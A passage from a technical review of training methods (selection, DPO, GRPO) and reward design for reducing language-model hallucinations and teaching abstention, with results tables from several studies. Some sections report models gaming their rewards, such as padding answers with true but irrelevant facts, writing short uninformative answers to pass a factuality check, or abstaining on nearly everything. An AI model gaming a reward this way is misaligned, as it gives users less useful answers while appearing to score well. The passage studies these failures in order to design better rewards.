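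GRPO improved on SFT in all three columns. Compared with the starting model, it cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while raising supported ones from 23.5 to 29.0, so shorter answers can't explain its gain in precision.

DPO reached almost the same precision as GRPO, but its win rate was much lower when GPT-4o judged the answers. The training method doesn't explain the whole difference, because the GRPO reward included relevance and the DPO pairs were chosen without considering it. For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with precision as the only reward, which gave both methods roughly the same score to learn from. That GRPO model had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. It beat DPO by about two points of precision, four supported claims and six points of win rate. The relevance bonus accounted for the other 11 points of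 the difference in win rate.

### What changing the reward did

The full reward that Chen and colleagues designed has three parts. If an answer contains $T$ checkable claims, of which $F$ have support, then

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer}]$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The extra 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero and reduces the advantage of very short answers. In the Anning example, the one-sentence biography drops from 100% to $5/6$, or 0.83, and the one-paragraph biography from 85% to $17/21$, or 0.81. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term puts the paragraph ahead, 1.10 to 1.01. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the single sentence still scores higher, unless the judge prefers only the paragraph and $\mu$ is 0.1.

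The researchers trained five models with GRPO, changing only $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
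| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail (second row) produced the highest precision in the table, and more supported claims than any other reward except the one in the last row. But GPT-4o preferred this model's answers only 36.9% of the time, because the model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Precision and detail level can therefore be misleading even together, and someone has to check relevance too.

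With the relevance bonus in place, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 added 15 supported claims per answer, but it also added six unsupported ones and lowered the win rate. Chen and colleagues consider both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ reasonable, depending on how much related information the user wants.

A developer could rank ten sampled answers by the same formula and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, so the loss of detail after SFT may come more from the scorer than from selection.

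Believing these gains also requires trusting the checker. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final test, although the two used different software and language models. Nobody fact-checked the answers by hand.

### The University of Washington and Ai2 study: the most factual of eight

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports much less success with selection. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which already reason before answering, and took their prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots.

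The SFT and DPO models were trained using eight answers per prompt, ranked by the share of claims that VeriScore marked correct. Three more models were trained with GRPO, each with a different reward: a language-model judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, the VeriScore percentage, or the contradiction check, which passes or fails each answer as a whole.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other real-world things. The short answers were to questions from PopQA and GPQA, which is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

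| Model | Hallucination rate, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| SFT on the best of 8 | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| GRPO, binary check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

SFT on the most factual answers had little effect. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered the hallucination rate on long answers from 66.2% to 63.8%, but the share of wrong answers on short questions rose slightly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes this to the fixed dataset, in which even the best of eight answers contained errors and the targets stayed the same as the model changed.

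The headline comparison, 60.9% for SFT against 37.5% for GRPO with the binary check, changes both the method and the scorer. The VeriScore rows isolate the effect of the method better, because all three methods learned from much the same score. The results were 60.9% for SFT, 53.4% for DPO and 40.6% for GRPO. This is the strongest evidence in either 2025 study that the training method matters for factual answers. However, GRPO had fresh samples throughout, so we can't tell from the 20-point gap how well selection would do if it had them too.

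Across the three GRPO rows, changing the reward moved the hallucination rate on long answers by 28 points, and training against the quality judge raised it above its level before training. In one example, the researchers corrected the factual error in an answer, and the judge raised its rating by only 0.1 points. Its ratings depended more on how much the answer covered.

Nobody paired selection with the binary check, the most successful scorer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* explains that scores of only 0 or 1 make it inefficient to collect data for SFT and DPO, presumably because the eight answers to a prompt often all pass or all fail. Keeping only the prompts with mixed results may not help. Chaudhry tried this with selection on the counting task described earlier, predicting that it would close most of the gap with GRPO, but the model scored 2.7 points lower than one trained on a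 broader mix of prompts. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

DPO can probably do better than this modest result. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, labelled each answer in their preference pairs as factual or not, swapped any pair in which people had preferred the less factual answer, and added invented falsehoods as bad examples. Their training also pushed harder on pairs with a clear difference in correctness. This cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. They used a different test, so the figures aren't comparable with those above, but the contrast suggests that the choice of pairs matters a lot.

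### Fewer claims or fewer false ones

On biographies, GRPO with the binary check cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Each answer therefore had about 16 fewer false claims on average. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, the model's answers also became shorter without losing more often.

This depended on the KL penalty. In a separate experiment with a weaker penalty, the model learned to pass the check by writing short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the penalty prevented this. A developer who used the binary check for plain selection would need another safeguard against short answers, such as a minimum length or a relevance score.

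The researchers also found that a yes-or-no score alone did not prevent such tricks. When they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a 50% threshold, the model's general answers still got worse. When they kept the percentage score but counted only contradicted claims as errors, the model made true but less relevant statements. Having the verifier rate answers from 0 to 10 encouraged whatever style it tended to rate highly. They conclude that the check works because it is binary and judges the whole answer at once.

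For short questions, the model learned to abstain. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results when its instructions allowed it to say "I don't know". The shares of correct answers and the abstention rates before training were calculated from the reported error rates and accuracies.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71.2% | 8% |
| PopQA | After GRPO with the binary check | 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
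| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50.0% | 1% |
| GPQA | After GRPO with the binary check | 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 44 points and the share of correct answers by about two, which is a very good trade for most users. The training didn't add knowledge, though. When the researchers made the model guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Its answers became truer because it stopped giving many of the false ones. SFT on the best of eight had almost no such effect, reducing the share of wrong answers on PopQA only from 71.2% to 70.4%.

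The trained model also expressed uncertainty in long answers, where the choice of measure can hide or exaggerate the benefit. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of several kinds of SFT, reports refusals, supported claims and precision separately. Its version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

None of the methods made the model much worse at mathematics or programming. The clearest damage was to open-ended answers, where GRPO with VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. The score was 53.9 with the binary check and 55.7 with SFT, though SFT changes the model so little that it could easily avoid doing harm.

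### Why selection gained eleven points in one study and one in the other

The two teams used nearly the same selection rule but got very different results. The number of samples can't explain the difference. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42.

The choice of questions can't explain why SFT helped Llama more than Qwen either. Both studies included biographies, and the starting models were about equally unreliable on them, with factual precision of 25.9% for Llama and 23.8% for Qwen, but SFT raised Llama's precision by 10.6 points and Qwen's by only 0.9.

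The most likely explanation is that Meta's SFT both selected better answers and taught Llama a new way of writing them. Llama wrote its ten answers after seeing two worked examples of careful reasoning about facts, then learned to write that way without the examples. Even training on a randomly chosen answer would have taught it the new format. Qwen3 already reasoned before answering and was trained on its own ordinary answers, so selection was the only source of improvement.

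Reasoning doesn't automatically make answers truer. On the same six sets of questions, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. But their two examples were specifically about getting facts right, so this format may well have helped. Part of Llama's gain could also come from its shorter answers, if it left out the riskier claims.

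The researchers could separate these effects by training a second Llama model on one of the ten answers chosen at random, as Lambert recommends. If its precision also rose by about ten points, selection would have contributed almost nothing. Without this comparison, the one-point gain in Qwen3-8B is probably the better estimate of how much one round of selection improves a model that already reasons. The starting models differ in other ways, though, and might respond differently.

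### Repeated selection with a factual scorer

Both 2025 studies drew their SFT samples once, before training, whereas RAFT draws new ones in every round. The two studies are good evidence that one round is weak, but they provide little evidence about what many rounds would do.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill the gap. It moves selection into pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Each document is cut into pieces of 128 tokens. For each piece, the candidates are the original text, a stronger model's rewrite and several continuations by the model in training. A judge scores the candidates for quality, safety or factuality. To score factuality, it compares the model's continuation with the original text, which is assumed to be accurate. One of the two training rules raises the probability of the highest-scoring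 candidate. This is reward-ranked fine-tuning, except that some candidates don't come from the model being trained. The other rule applies DPO to the best and worst candidates.

Tan and colleagues report a 36.2% relative improvement in factuality over standard pretraining for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used both training rules, and a stronger model supplied some of the text and all of the judgements, so the figure doesn't measure how much a model can gain by selecting among its own answers.

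In the closest test so far, *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions directly, without reasoning first or looking anything up. For one method, repeated selection, they sampled answers from the latest model, fine-tuned on the correct ones and repeated the process. They compared this with GRPO, DPO and ordinary SFT. A language model graded each answer against the answer key. On 200 answers that people also checked, its grades matched theirs 92% of the time, and it never accepted an answer they rejected.

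The researchers removed every test question about a fact in the training set, so a model couldn't improve by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Repeated selection | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
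| GRPO | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Excluding SimpleQA, repeated selection improved accuracy for every model on every test, by 4.3 points on average. The models had to answer every question, so each additional correct answer meant one fewer false one. Reinforcement learning with GRPO did better than selection in all nine cases and gained 10.1 points on average, so selection's gain was a little over two-fifths as large. Selection's lead over SFT was less consistent, and it scored slightly below SFT on PopQA.

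Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to its use of wrong answers. They may be right, but their comparison can't establish this, because GRPO and repeated selection can also differ in how often they resample and how large their updates are. In the mathematics experiments, RAFT came much closer to GRPO when both drew new answers equally often. Reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't seem to depend on GRPO, since PPO did about as well as GRPO on Natural Questions.

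Surprisingly, practising some facts improved the recall of others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models already had the other facts but rarely produced them. After reinforcement learning, the models often did as well in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually find the same answers. Taking a vote among 32 answers from an untrained model helped only slightly, because the right answer was often present but not the most common.

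The same study helps explain why a single round of selection achieves so little. Before training, the model failed about 18% of the training questions in all 128 attempts. Training on these questions alone, with GRPO, produced about 83% of the gain from the full set. The model eventually produced some right answers during training, and then became more likely to give them again. A developer who samples eight or ten answers per question only once, before training, will almost never find a right answer to one of these questions. Sampling again in every round gives more chances to find one.

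Neither selection nor reinforcement learning raised accuracy on SimpleQA, whose questions are difficult enough that the untrained models answered only about 4% of them correctly.

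## Facts the model does not know, and answers that admit it

Ranking a model's answers can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The most truthful response is then to admit not knowing, and the three views differ most sharply on how to train a model to do that. Supporters of selection point out that it at least doesn't push the model to state facts it never learned. Supporters of reinforcement learning reply that selection still rewards guesses that happen to be right, while reinforcement learning also penalises wrong ones. Those who put the scorer first argue that neither method will teach a model to say "I don't know" unless the score rewards that answer enough.

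### The harm in teaching new facts

Human-written training answers often contain facts that the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning such facts makes a model less reliable about the facts it already knows. They used a PaLM 2 model and short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is. They asked the model each question with ten sets of worked examples, each time taking one answer at temperature zero and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of about 36% of the facts.

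They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had dropped. A linear fit to the results gives

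$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half the training facts are unknown, learning that half costs about four points. With that mix, accuracy in fact fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model answered every test question, so each lost right answer became a false one. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training set.

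These results come from a single model, but later work supports them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training reduces the problem.

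Selection avoids the worst of this harm if it keeps only right answers, because a fact that the model never states can't become a target. But it doesn't avoid all of it. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category of fact at a time:

| Training facts: how often the untrained model was right | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always, at temperature zero | 40.5% | 40.0% |
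| Sometimes, at temperature zero | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Selection can turn facts from the third row into training targets because it needs only one right answer among $K$ samples. Long training on these facts lowered overall accuracy by almost four points. On the facts the model had known best, accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 73.5%. A developer who keeps such answers should therefore stop training early.

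### The model's own biographies

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar problem with long answers. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents made its biographies much more accurate, raising factual precision on 183 test people from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then trained the model on each kind of biography and tested it without documents:

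| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, best against worst from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, with documents against from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The more accurate training biographies produced the less accurate model. The difference was small after SFT but very large after DPO, probably because DPO pushed the model towards details it could not recall. Training on unranked biographies that the model wrote from memory didn't help either. Precision rose only when FActScore was used to rank the model's own biographies, so training on the model's own answers avoids this harm but isn't enough to improve precision without ranking.

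The same pattern appeared when Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B as a general assistant. After SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, its biographies had a precision of 44.7%. When they replaced the human answers to factual requests with the model's own, precision was 49.5%. Each biography had about seven fewer unsupported claims and only one fewer supported claim. The model followed instructions about as well as it did when trained only on human answers.

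### Lucky guesses

Gekhman and colleagues asked a model what kind of work Scott McGrew does. At temperature zero, its answers included "film director" and "actor". Its random samples included "musician" and the correct answer, "journalist". The model may have had a faint memory of McGrew's occupation, or it may just have been guessing common ones, but a scorer with an answer key would mark "journalist" correct either way.

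Suppose the model is only guessing, and each guess has a 20% chance of being right. With $K = 8$, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

Selection would therefore keep a confident, correct answer to 83% of such questions. Every kept answer would be true, but training on them would teach the model to answer confidently when it is wrong four times out of five. Memorising these answers doesn't help with new questions, so 80% of the model's answers to similar ones would be false. Saying "I don't know" would avoid those false answers but also lose the 20% that are right by luck. Increasing $K$ makes the problem worse, since with $K = 32$ selection would find a right answer to 99.9% of these questions.

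This is a derivation, not an experimental result, and the evidence for it is mixed. The harm from facts that the model got right only in random samples supports it, as does the finding in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that SFT on the most factual of eight answers left the rate of wrong short answers almost unchanged. But in *Beyond Reasoning*, the study of short factual questions by Yang, Zang and colleagues, repeated selection improved recall of facts outside the training set. Some rare right answers must therefore come from weak knowledge that training can strengthen, rather than from luck.

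### When abstaining pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such errors partly to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

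Selection with an answer key works like these exams, because only right answers earn a place in the training set. The obvious fix is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores $+1$, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty $c$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
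|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question so that the model can adjust to it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning and suggests a wrong-answer penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

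Because best-of-$K$ uses only the order of the scores, it keeps the lucky guess whenever there is one, whether $c$ is 1 or 100. GRPO does respond to the penalty. Suppose eight samples contain one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, with $c = 1$. The mean score is $-0.625$ and the standard deviation is 0.70, which gives these training weights:

| Answer | Number | Best-of-8 | GRPO, each |
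|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.33 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO still reinforces the lucky guess, but the seven guesses have a total weight of $-0.90$, so the update makes guessing less likely overall and abstaining more likely. An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group's average score is below zero, which happens exactly when the fraction of guesses that are right is below $c/(1+c)$. GRPO thus applies the threshold to each group of samples.

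Training on scored responses can teach a model to admit it doesn't know a fact only if the score ranks abstentions above wrong answers. The model must also abstain sometimes already, so that there are abstentions to reinforce. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, GRPO penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong guess.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on trivia and multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, which makes answering worthwhile only above a 60% chance of being right, it increasingly abstained. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how abstaining was scored.

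The contradiction check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scores "I don't know" as highly as a right answer, so only the KL penalty keeps the model from declining every question. Training raised the model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it still got most of them wrong.

### Making "I don't know" a training target

Selection can also teach a model to abstain if the developer changes the training targets. Best-of-$K$ ignores how many of the $K$ sampled answers were right, but the fraction that were right is a rough estimate of $p$, the model's chance of answering correctly. The developer can use a right answer as the target if enough of the samples match the answer key, and "I don't know" otherwise.

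With $K = 8$ and a threshold of 50%, at least five answers would have to be right. A question the model gets right 20% of the time would pass only about 1% of the time, compared with 83% under plain selection. But eight samples give a noisy estimate. A question the model gets right 70% of the time would fail about 19% of the time, and the model would learn to abstain on a question it usually answers correctly. A larger $K$ reduces this error, whereas in plain selection it only lets through more lucky guesses.

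Meta used a version of this idea for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states the principle that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
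5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal as the training target.

Because the pretraining data also contains errors, Meta added a small set of labelled answers on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Two experiments suggest that such targets work. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers for unknown facts with "I don't know" in the training set where half the facts were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

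Kang and colleagues tested whether it matters which questions have "I don't know" as their training target. When they used that target for unfamiliar questions, the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to questions at random, its abstentions had no relation to familiarity. They conclude that a model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the targets it was trained on for such questions. If those targets were confident answers, it makes up a confident answer, which is why training on lucky guesses is a concern.

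Long answers are harder, because the model should leave out the details it doesn't know and keep the rest. Writing such targets by hand is expensive, so Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that estimates how many claims are true. A reward model's scores are also unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, and scores that are too high do the most damage because they encourage false claims. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers gave much too high scores on such subjects. Another, based on Llama-2-7B and trained on that model's own answers, avoided this because its training answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores. With this reward model, 64% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 53% with the other reward model and 47% with SFT alone. For plots of films and books, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. A developer who ranks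 samples with a reward model could also train it on answers from the model it is based on.

### TruthRL: three scores instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared selection with reinforcement learning when both can teach a model to abstain. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and scored a right answer $+1$, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-1$. They trained on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets.

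Their selection baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, extended to include abstentions. They drew 256 answers to each training question. If any was right, the training target was the model's own reasoning leading to a right answer; otherwise, it was reasoning that ended in "I don't know". Another baseline, R-Tuning, divided the questions the same way but took its targets from the answer key, without the model's reasoning. The table shows averages over the four tests, without retrieved documents. The abstention rate is the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

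| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT on the answer key | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Selection with abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| GRPO, two scores | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
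| GRPO, three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Selection cut Qwen's wrong answers by 13 points with no loss of right ones, but made Llama slightly worse. GRPO with three scores cut wrong answers by 33 points for Llama and by almost 49 for Qwen. It did not add knowledge, since both models gave slightly fewer right answers.

Changing the score mattered even more than changing the method. When an abstention scored $-1$, the same as a wrong answer, GRPO led to the most right answers, but both models also produced more falsehoods than before training. Selection led to fewer falsehoods than GRPO with this score.

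The selection baseline could have been stronger. It counted a question as known if even one of 256 sampled answers was right. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples is right, so questions the model nearly always gets wrong would usually count as known. But this can't fully explain why the baseline abstained so rarely, because R-Tuning split the questions the same way and abstained far more. Wei and colleagues didn't try a stricter rule, such as requiring half the samples to be right, so their results don't show how well selection could do.

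Abstention learned through R-Tuning can also generalise badly. The Llama model trained this way refused 91.3% of grade-school mathematics questions. The selection model refused only 0.9% and got 79.5% right, compared with 83.0% before training and 84.6% after GRPO with three scores.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, this time giving Llama retrieved documents. If right and wrong answers score $+1$ and $-1$ and an abstention scores $a$, answering pays when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The results on CRAG moved in the expected direction:

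| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They prefer a score of 0 for abstaining, but their overall measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention earned half a point in the final test as well, the model in the last row would score highest. The best score for abstaining depends on how much harm a false answer does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

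Fresh samples helped here too. With retrieved documents, Llama answered 51.1% of questions incorrectly after DPO on a fixed set of pairs and 31.7% after three rounds with new pairs, though a fourth round raised the rate to 42.8%. With GRPO, the rate was 18.8%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fixed data doesn't reflect changes in what the model knows.

The three-valued score needs a reliable checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based one, the model learned to abstain on almost everything. It answered only 3.6% of questions wrongly, but it answered almost none correctly.

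A model can abstain too much even with a better checker. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and reports that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. In such a group, "I don't know" always scores highest, even if the model would have found the right answer with a few more samples. *KARL* proposes a reward that accounts for what the model knows. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, instead adjust the abstention reward during training based on how much the sampled answers agree. Their method did modestly better than a fixed three-valued score, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy.
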